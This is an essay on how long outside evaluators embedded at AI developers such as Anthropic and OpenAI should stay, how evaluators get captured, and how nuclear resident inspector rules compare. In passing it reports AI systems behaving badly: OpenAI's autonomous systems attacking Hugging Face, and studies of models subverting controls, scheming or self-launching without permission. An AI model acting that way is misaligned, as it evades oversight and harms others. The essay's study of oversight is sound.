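# How long outside overseers should stay inside an AI developer: rotation, tenure limits and the risk of capture

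## Outside overseers now working inside AI developers

An embedded overseer is a person from government or an independent body who works inside a company to assess it. Bank supervisors and nuclear regulators have used them for decades. In the autumn of 2026, the practice spread to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave staff from the nonprofit evaluator METR a workspace and access to internal tools. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR. Until then, outsiders had often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release.

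A posting is one continuous assignment of an embedded overseer to one company or site. Tenure is the total time an overseer, or an overseeing organisation, has spent on the same company, so an organisation can build up years of tenure through a string of short postings. A tenure limit is a rule that ends a posting after a fixed time, and rotation is the planned replacement of one overseer or overseeing organisation with another. Both are meant to prevent capture, which is when an overseer's judgments serve the company instead of the public. Capture can happen without bribery, through familiarity, meaning the trust, sympathy and shared assumptions that come with daily contact and can weaken scepticism.

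The argument for letting overseers stay is that they build up site knowledge, which is knowledge of one company's systems, people and habits rather than general expertise. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the danger often lies as much in how a company runs and supervises a model as in the model itself, for example in whether the company's monitors cover every internal use. Apollo pointed to a recent attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before the end of development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Outsiders learn about monitoring gaps and office habits slowly, and they take much of that knowledge with them when they leave. A tenure limit therefore certainly loses knowledge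 each time an overseer is replaced, while its benefit is much harder to observe.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Under the commitment, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the team would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models (the degree to which they pursue what their developers intend) and of the training processes behind them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that the access had begun. It also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and reported early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

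According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove material in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

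METR had weaker rights before the new arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review came out on 20 October, after the new arrangement had become public, but METR had agreed to it under the old terms.

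METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first large product of the closer access. It covered how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, a little over eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

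Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep its confidential information from helping competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public still has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

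Tenure matters more when evidence is redacted. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that published evidence lets outsiders evaluate the evaluators and makes it harder for companies to get away with choosing overly friendly ones. When a company withholds the evidence, readers have to rely more on what they know about the people who saw it, including who they are, how long they have been inside the company and what they stand to gain from staying.

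Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the posting, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities work, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Eleven weeks is a short time for sympathies to form, but wanting another posting can influence an evaluator from the first day.

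### The four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of employee-like access on 12 September. OpenAI set out the programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each assessor has its own subject and terms.

Apollo Research's four-month posting at OpenAI is the longest with a published end date. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look at whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Two public reports are to follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,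 quotes the conditions on what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

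Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. The team gets a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more access during the review, but OpenAI decides each request, and Transluce will publish which ones were granted and declined. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and temporary workspace. Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

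METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, on alignment, it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The second would test OpenAI's monitoring systems, but the agreement on it is only preliminary.

Goodfire's role is harder to classify. The company will embed researchers who study the internal workings of models. OpenAI says their findings are mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. People who work mainly to help a company's engineers may do a great deal for safety, but they are closer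 to consultants than to overseers, so limiting their tenure would matter less.

Critics have focused on the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

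Under these restrictions, an overseer who spends four months talking only to approved colleagues will learn less about the company than one who has open access for the same time, and will probably become less familiar with its staff. A tenure limit borrowed from a setting with open access may therefore remove an OpenAI assessor who is still learning the basics.

### The White House Accord and the role of governments

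Part of the pressure for these programmes comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

A company and its auditor can satisfy a pledge in those words even if the auditor never works on site or visits for only six weeks. OpenAI has presented its programme as a way of meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but adds that the programme still falls short of Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access. Anthropic's description of the Accord's pledge gives no period after which an auditor must leave.

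None of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have named is a government body, but governments are involved indirectly. METR lists the AI Security Institute, a British government body, among its donors, and earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators. EconoTimes reports that the proposal will cover funding, access and independence. Even with such support, the overseers would still be employees of private organisations, whereas a state inspectorate would post its own officers to a developer and recall them when it chose.

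### What the published terms provide on length of stay

The most widely endorsed standard is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Its five conditions are that evaluators are independent and keep editorial control; companies embed several organisations with different expertise; methods, findings and terms are public; companies do not retaliate against unwelcome conclusions; and evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees. The letter sets no tenure limit and no rules for renewal or rotation.

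Two of the conditions nevertheless bear on tenure. If several organisations work in the same company, one can notice when another has become too lenient, and the company loses less site knowledge when one leaves. The condition on retaliation includes funding that continues even when the findings are unflattering, which would give an evaluator one less reason to please its host. The signatories describe their list as incomplete and call for such conditions to be standardised, codified and enforced. They give the example of AEF-1, the Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to document the terms of its pilot.

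According to Transluce's announcement, the pilot lasts six weeks, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment based on broader and deeper access. Neither has published a rule on how many such assessments Transluce may carry out in a row, or on whether the same people may return.

OpenAI's protocols include a part on "conflict disclosures & cool off periods". A cooling-off period is usually a time after a posting when an overseer may not take a job with the company they oversaw. Such a rule doesn't limit how long the posting lasts. In a short statement on its website, METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing any that remain. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. The statement has no provision on tenure.

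Apollo has said it prefers long access. It summarised its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September, as a framework "centered on claim-based, publicly reported assessments", and a day later it wrote that evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to check a developer's safety claims. Anyone drafting a tenure rule should compare it with the full text of those principles, AEF-1 and METR's conflict-of-interest policy, because evaluators would have to amend them.

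The current postings are short, at six weeks, eleven weeks and four months, but the organisations were working with the developers before these began. Anthropic worked with METR on several reviews of its risk reports in the year before October 2026. Apollo had already tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, and had studied with OpenAI how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. A tenure limit that counted only the days of a single posting would miss this earlier work. Amodei promised "ongoing" access without giving an end date.

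### Who can end a posting

Anthropic's arrangement with METR rests on a unilateral commitment by the company. Gyges concludes that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion." He also considers METR too small and too close to Anthropic socially to serve as a check. His point about authority holds even if METR is independent, because Anthropic supplies the workspace, equipment and system access, and has already narrowed one assessment while it was under way by dropping the check on computing power. METR can respond by leaving and publicly explaining why, but how much that would hurt Anthropic depends on how much the public trusts METR.

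At OpenAI, the postings end by agreement when the pilot is over. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. The committee is independent of management but belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, so no body outside the OpenAI group makes the final decision. The terms Transluce has published do not cover early termination by either side. OpenAI reviews and approves each staff member before they start, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

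Amodei's pledge and Anthropic's later announcement both compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The physical arrangement is similar, but the legal position is very different. Under section 481 of title 12 of the United States Code, the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal official, appoints national bank examiners and decides how often they examine each bank. They may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Under section 1818 of the same title, federal banking agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it and remove its managers. Anyone who corruptly obstructs a federal bank examination faces up to five years in prison under section 1517 of title 18.

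A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, choose among them or remove evidence from their reports to the supervisor, and the supervisor can rotate them without the bank's permission. But an evaluator that wants to rotate its staff at an AI developer needs the developer to admit the replacements, and at OpenAI each new person would probably need separate approval. Rotating individuals would also not reduce the pressure that METR described, because the evaluator would still need the company's consent for its next posting.

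## How an overseer loses independence, and which losses grow with time

An overseer's judgments can come to serve the company by six routes: personal familiarity, adopting the company's way of seeing, reluctance to reverse one's own earlier judgments, reliance on the company for information, fear of losing access, and hope of a job there. Only the first three clearly grow with time on site, and reliance on the company for information usually shrinks. A tenure limit is therefore not a remedy for the whole problem, though it can look like one when all six are called capture.

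### Familiarity and the company's way of seeing

An overseer can lose independence through the personal familiarity that develops in ordinary work. An overseer who sits near a monitoring team for months learns which engineers are careful and starts to take their word without asking for the logs. This saves time and usually does no harm, but the overseer then checks least where an error would be most surprising. When a serious problem turns up, the finding will hurt someone the overseer likes, so they may word it gently, raise it in private or give the team another month to fix it. These effects grow with continued contact, probably fastest in the early months. Because a successor arrives without the friendships, rotating individuals works better against familiarity than against the other ways of losing independence. Replacing the whole organisation would also work, but would lose far more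 site knowledge.

An overseer can also come to think like the company without befriending anyone. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak tried to explain why American regulators so often went along with the banks before 2008, even where nobody had bribed them or promised them jobs. He argued that regulators lean towards the positions of people they see as members of their own group or as having higher social, economic or intellectual standing, and of people in their social networks. He called this "cultural capture".

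An overseer at an AI developer might lose independence by adopting the researchers' language. Suppose researchers call a certain failure a "known limitation", and the overseer picks up the phrase because it makes conversation easier. The phrase implies that the failure isn't urgent. After a few months the overseer no longer asks whether it is urgent, and sincerely believes they have made up their own mind. Outsiders would find this very hard to tell apart from honest persuasion, since the researchers may be right.

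Kwak's mechanisms have the most influence where the evidence doesn't settle the question, which is often the case in AI. Cotra describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent, with no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it. An overseer who studies such data with the company's researchers every day will find it natural to start from their interpretation.

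The longer overseers stay, the more of the developer's assumptions they come to share, though they may arrive with some already. Replacing an overseer helps only partly, because the newcomer learns the predecessor's vocabulary along with the useful facts while the two work together during the handover. A new organisation whose staff trained in another field would share fewer of these assumptions, but would also misunderstand more at first.

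### Earlier judgments and the company's information

Suppose an overseer approves a company's monitoring system in the spring, and in the autumn finds a gap that was there all along. Reporting it accurately means admitting that they missed it, so it is more comfortable to call the gap new or minor. Barry Staw studied a similar reluctance in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Business students decided how much research money to give one of a company's divisions after learning how an earlier decision to fund it had turned out. They gave the most when they had made the earlier decision themselves and it had gone badly.

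This pressure grows with every judgment on record, and the record may belong to an organisation as well as a person. METR's *Updates*, its dated list of publications, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between 28 October 2025 and 5 November 2026. A new METR employee who found a mistake in the first review would have to embarrass colleagues to report it, which is easier than admitting one's own mistake but still unpleasant. Replacing the organisation removes the problem. A back-check, in which someone else independently examines a matter the overseer has already judged, may also remove it at lower cost.

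An overseer can also lose independence by relying on the company for information. The company chooses which documents to hand over, writes the summaries and picks the people who answer questions. The overseer can test what they receive but has trouble noticing what is missing. Because they depend on the goodwill of the staff who help them, they may also ask fewer awkward questions.

An overseer can rely entirely on the developer for non-public evidence, as happened in one of METR's early reviews. All the non-public evidence for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came from Anthropic, and it consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees.

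METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is a more revealing case. Anthropic had argued, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Five people at first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

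METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic's summary was wrong. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations. The reviewers were alert, but they could catch the error only because Anthropic gave them enough information.

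Overseers tend to depend less on the developer for information the longer they stay on site. An overseer who has spent a year there knows which logs exist, which team keeps them and which official summaries are incomplete. A newcomer has to ask, so rotation brings the dependence back, and a new oversight organisation knows even less at the start. The remedy is direct access to systems and staff, and even long tenure doesn't help much without it.

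### Jobs and future access

An overseer can lose independence by hoping for a job at the company, even without an explicit offer. They see that the company pays well, does interesting work and hires people with their skills. They begin to wonder how a finding will look to a future manager, and a doubtful point becomes easier to drop. A long posting gives the company more time to notice a good candidate, but the hope may be strongest near the end, when the overseer needs somewhere to go. A tenure limit could therefore strengthen that hope. Replacing the overseer doesn't help, because the successor can have the same hope, whichever organisation employs them. A cooling-off period addresses the problem directly by barring overseers from joining the company for a set time after they leave.

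Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, cites METR's own disclosures to report that one of the evaluators in its recent assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR still answered "No" under employment on its form for AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, because that question covers only staff who work for the company while they evaluate it. A tenure limit would not have helped, because the job talks began before any likely limit would have ended the posting.

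An evaluation organisation can lose independence because it fears losing access, even if nobody there likes the company or shares its beliefs. Its staff, research plans and reputation all depend on companies letting it in, so its managers agree to softer terms and choose their disputes carefully. The people doing the assessment then learn which disputes their managers will support.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set themselves running without human knowledge or permission. METR was unusually open in acknowledging that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this had affected the design of the exercise and some judgment calls. It let any company withdraw silently until that company approved the use of its non-public information, and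 it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

METR stands by its conclusions, and it did not need the companies' approval for the final report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. Leaving out a weak, marginal claim is also ordinary good editing. Letting a company leave silently seems more serious, because readers would never have learned that it had joined and then left when the questions became uncomfortable.

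The assessment window was a single month, so long postings cannot explain these concessions. The fear of losing access was there from the start, though it may grow as an organisation hires people and makes plans around its access. Sending different METR staff would not have changed that fear, nor would sending another evaluator that also needed the companies' consent.

The table lists the implications of each route. These are inferences from how the routes work, and nobody has yet measured them at AI developers.

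| Route | Does it grow with tenure? | Does replacing the person remove it? | Does replacing the organisation remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal familiarity | Yes | Mostly, unless the successor has the same friends | Mostly, on the same condition |
| The company's way of seeing | Yes, but it can predate the posting | Partly | Mostly, if the new staff have a different background |
| Reluctance to reverse earlier judgments | Yes, with each judgment on record | Partly, since colleagues' judgments remain | Yes |
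| Reliance on the company for information | No, it usually shrinks | No, a newcomer relies on it more | No, and more site knowledge goes |
| Hope of a job at the company | Not reliably | No | No |
| The organisation's fear of losing access | Little, as it exists from the start | No | No, if the successor also needs the company's consent |

### Favours as a repeated exchange

Economists have a more exact account of one kind of capture, in which the overseer and the company trade favours. Jean Tirole set out the basic model in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). A principal wants work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor reports on the agent. The agent's output depends partly on effort and partly on conditions the principal cannot see. When conditions are good, the agent can produce the expected output with little effort, and gains as long as the principal doesn't find out. The supervisor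 sometimes gets proof of the conditions, which it can hide but cannot forge.

The agent will then pay the supervisor to report finding nothing, up to the amount the agent would gain from the principal's ignorance. The principal can defend against this by rewarding the supervisor for evidence at least as much as the agent would pay to suppress it, or by changing the agent's contract so that the agent gains less from secrecy.

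In Tirole's terms, the public is the principal, the AI developer is the agent and the embedded overseer is the supervisor. His assumption that supervisors hide evidence but don't invent it fits well, because the easiest favour an overseer can do a developer is to leave something out. There is little sign of either of his defences at AI developers. An evaluator earns no bonus for a damaging finding and may put its next posting at risk.

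Tirole assumed that both sides would keep their secret bargain, even though no court would enforce it. In David Martimort's model, from *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (1999), the agency and the industry keep the bargain because each expects to gain from later dealings. Collusion becomes easier as their relationship ages, and the best response is to give an older agency less discretion and stricter rules. Martimort modelled the agency as a whole, so his argument applies to the tenure of an overseeing organisation at least as much as to that of its staff.

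A version simpler than either model shows what an end date does. In each round, the overseer leaves out a finding. The omission is worth *V* to the company and brings the overseer a loss of *C*, in risk and bad conscience. The company is then supposed to repay the favour, at a loss of *R* to itself. If it doesn't, the overseer grants no more favours. Let *p* be the probability that another round follows.

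By repaying, the company keeps alive a stream of future rounds, each worth *V* − *R*. The expected number of those rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*), so repaying is worthwhile only if

*R* ≤ *p*(*V* − *R*)/(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *R* ≤ *pV*.

The overseer wants a repayment of at least *C*, what the omission costs them. The bargain can therefore survive only if *C* ≤ *pV*, where *p* is the chance of another round and *V* is what the omission is worth to the company. If the omission is worth 10 to the company and costs the overseer 6, the chance of another round must be at least 60 percent.

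A known end date does more to prevent an exchange of favours than a lower probability, *p*, that the overseer stays for another round. In the last round the company has nothing further to gain, so it won't repay a favour. The overseer foresees this and grants none. The company then has no reason to repay in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the regulator might instead recall the overseer at any moment, *p* is lower, but a bargain can still survive if *p* stays high enough.

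People don't usually reason all the way back from the end date like this. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that a small doubt about whether the other side is purely calculating can sustain cooperation until close to the end. So a known end date should reduce such favours, especially near the end, but not eliminate them.

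It also affects only favours to be returned later in the same posting. A company that returns a favour at once doesn't need a continuing relationship with the overseer, and one that offers a job in return can do so after the posting ends. An overseer who goes easy on friends expects nothing in exchange. And if the evaluator's organisation expects to return, its relationship with the company continues after one employee's posting ends. METR has published its first large assessment from inside Anthropic, but the company has promised ongoing access, so both can expect further assessments.

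### The dispute over METR's independence

In an essay published on 16 September 2026, Gyges argues that METR was never independent, even long before any posting, and that "regulatory capture" is therefore too generous a term. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also disclosed that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some staff of AI developers. Under the rules for accountants, Gyges says, auditors would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and any history between the auditor's managers and the client's managers would also matter. He argues that by this standard METR would probably have to step aside from assessing Anthropic.

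His objections about money are less direct. METR accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models, and Gyges estimates that these are worth millions of dollars. He also points out that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that the programme was funded by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that he cannot prove it.

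METR discloses the tokens, which it calls "significant" and uses for evaluations, research and engineering. It says it takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It also says it raised commitments of about $71 million from other donors in the six months to August 2026, which makes it hard to believe that METR would soften a finding to pay its salaries. But METR still needs Anthropic's permission to work inside the company, and donors can't provide that. Anthropic itself holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes much closer to meeting the financial part of that standard than the operational part.

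Disclosure is METR's other standing reply, and Gyges gives it credit for candour. Readers who know about a friendship can discount a favourable finding, but they can't know by how much, and the friendship still affects the evaluator. Disclosure forms also miss some pressures. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives a favourable verdict because he fears that the company won't otherwise hire him or invite him back, and points out that no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would catch this. METR voluntarily disclosed such a pressure in its Frontier Risk Report, but a less candid evaluator could complete the form without mentioning it.

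METR's best defence is the criticism it has published. In its May 2026 review, METR said that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Besides the miscounted answer, METR objected that the survey was small, that the survey's title and wording might have nudged employees towards low estimates, and that Anthropic had ignored the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not. When Anthropic prepared to correct its report, METR wrote an updated review that left out the points the correction would settle, then published both versions and recommended the original to readers.

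METR also disagreed with Anthropic after METR staff had worked inside the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had filed to go public ten days earlier, and an evaluator anxious to please the company would have been unlikely to contest that point then.

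These findings show METR will criticise Anthropic's evidence and reasoning in public, but they are weaker evidence on whether it would reject one of Anthropic's main conclusions. In its October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026 reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk in question was low or very low. It may have agreed because the risk was in fact low. In May, METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, and that it relied on outside evidence, including its own tests of the model.

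Changes between drafts are just as hard to interpret. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. METR explains that Anthropic had fixed many of the problems between drafts, which is what a good review should achieve. But a reviewer who gave in to pressure would produce similar numbers. Someone without METR's ties would have to recheck the same material to determine which had happened.

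Gyges also blames METR for letting Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors stand. METR was more modest in an earlier statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. It denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude, described its work on them as informal pilots, and said it had not meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". Much of the dispute is about the gap between what METR has claimed for itself and what Anthropic is asking the public to believe with its pledge.

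### An overseer who arrives with friends inside

An evaluator who has never worked at a developer may still share a social circle, an office building and a view of AI risk with many of its staff. This person would start the job trusting several of the people whose work they will assess and using the staff's vocabulary, and would lose friends over a harsh report. A one-year limit on the posting would not change those friendships. If the successor came from the same circle, they would be just as friendly with the staff and would not yet know where to find the company's logs.

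Such ties are common in the field. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That answers the charge of a formal conflict during the investigation, but the marriage and the couple's professional circle predate the board seat.

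AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. They have a point about expertise, since a rule that barred everyone with a friend at Anthropic or OpenAI might exclude many of the people able to understand the models. Critics also single out some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and counts catastrophic AI risk among its main concerns. Shared beliefs don't always favour the company, though. An overseer with those concerns might trust a company's staff too easily and still judge its models more harshly than a stranger would.

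Earlier ties have to be dealt with when choosing who gets the posting. A regulator or evaluator can keep people away from assessments of their close friends or former teams, put someone from another field on each team, and have a second organisation check the most important findings. A tenure limit can help only if it includes time spent at the developer before the posting. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. If METR ever assigned that person to Anthropic, they would count as a newcomer under a limit that started on the first day of the posting, despite their long experience as an Anthropic employee.

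## Resident inspectors at nuclear plants: the seven-year limit

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian reactors. It has posted inspectors at nuclear plants since the 1970s, and it limits how long each of them may stay at one site. The limit was seven years from 1997 until September 2025, when the NRC raised it to ten because it was struggling to fill the posts. The agency has decades of experience with a tenure limit, but the reasons it has given for changing the limit have had little to do with evidence on how time at a plant affects an inspector's judgment.

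### What residents do and how the programme began

Resident inspectors work at the plant full time. They watch tests, repairs and control room operations, keep track of the plant's condition, and make the first assessment when something goes wrong. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) normally assigns two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. A site should not go more than three working days in a row without a qualified inspector. Inspectors must spend at least 50 hours a year inspecting each site at night, on weekends or on holidays, at times staff can't predict.

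Before the resident inspector programme, inspectors travelled to plants from five regional offices. They spent about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by Congress's audit office. A two-year trial of inspectors based at or near the plants began in June 1974. The NRC formally adopted the idea in 1977 and posted twenty inspectors the next year, according to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* by the Union of Concerned Scientists.

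The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 sped up the expansion of the resident inspector program. NRC inspectors had to drive in from the regional office near Philadelphia, and for hours officials in Washington tried to work out the reactor's condition over the telephone. A resident could have checked the company's account on the spot. By 1981, the NRC had residents at every operating plant.

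An early NRC account of the programme reported that the agency relied less on reviewing records because residents could watch the work themselves. It called the resident the NRC's expert on how the company operates. This knowledge of the site was a major reason for having residents.

### The rules on objectivity

Most of the objectivity rules are in Chapter 0102 of the NRC's inspection manual, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*. The March 2025 version requires inspectors to be "free from both partiality and antagonism" towards a plant's owner and staff. The rule should cover antagonism because a long posting can make relations hostile as well as friendly, and a tenure limit ends the posting in either case.

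The table compares the March 2025 version with the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Reactor Facilities* (2005) and the 2013 edition of the same chapter.

| Rule in chapter 0102 | 2005 | 2013 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest posting at one site | 7 years | 7 years | No figure; chapter 2515 sets the limit |
| Number of sites in a career | No cap | No cap | No cap |
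| Inspection at another site | 1 week a year | 1 week a year | 1 week a year |
| Line manager visits one of their sites | Monthly | Quarterly | Quarterly |
| Line manager watches each inspector on site | Yearly | Yearly, if practicable | Yearly, if practicable |
| Regional head or deputy visits | About one site a month | About one site a month | Each site at least every 2 years |
| Written record of each inspector's objectivity | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly, in the performance review |

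Chapter 2515, which covers the reactor inspection programme, now limits residents to ten years, though the current chapter 0102 doesn't mention a limit. Promotion from resident to senior resident does not restart the clock. The head of the NRC's reactor office must approve extensions beyond ten years, except that a regional head can let an inspector due to leave in winter or early spring stay until summer.

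An inspector can spend a whole career as a resident by moving from plant to plant, because the NRC does not cap the number of sites. The agency keeps the inspector's general expertise and loses only their site knowledge. But the limit applies to time at each site, not with each company, so the seven years restart when a resident moves to another plant with the same owner.

Under the current rules, an inspector may also return to a former site after at least four years in other assignments. The regional head must document the reasons, taking into account whether the plant's senior managers have changed and whether other qualified candidates are available. The wait is meant to weaken friendships, and four years is more than enough for most of them to cool, but it does not address an inspector's reluctance to reverse their own earlier judgments.

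Line managers do much of the day-to-day checking. They talk to residents several times a week and consider, for example, whether an inspector independently verifies what the company provides and whether the facts support the findings. If a pattern suggests that an inspector is losing objectivity, regional management must act immediately. Managers also ask the plant's executives about their dealings with inspectors. The answers can expose an inspector who treats staff unfairly, but a captured inspector is unlikely to attract complaints. Inspectors who know that their manager will ask the company about them also have a reason to be agreeable.

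Chapter 0102 expects inspectors to keep their personal and working relationships unbiased, but sets no specific limits on friendships or investments. A separate federal rule bars certain NRC employees from owning securities in listed nuclear companies. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, reported that 11 employees had disclosed owning such securities within the past year. Its completed investigations found breaches of the rule, but no evidence that the employees had worked substantially on matters involving those companies.

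Residents must spend a week each year at another site. This is inexpensive, and they lose almost no knowledge of their own plant by doing it. The visit gives them something to compare their plant with, but a week is probably too short to undo habits formed during the rest of the year.

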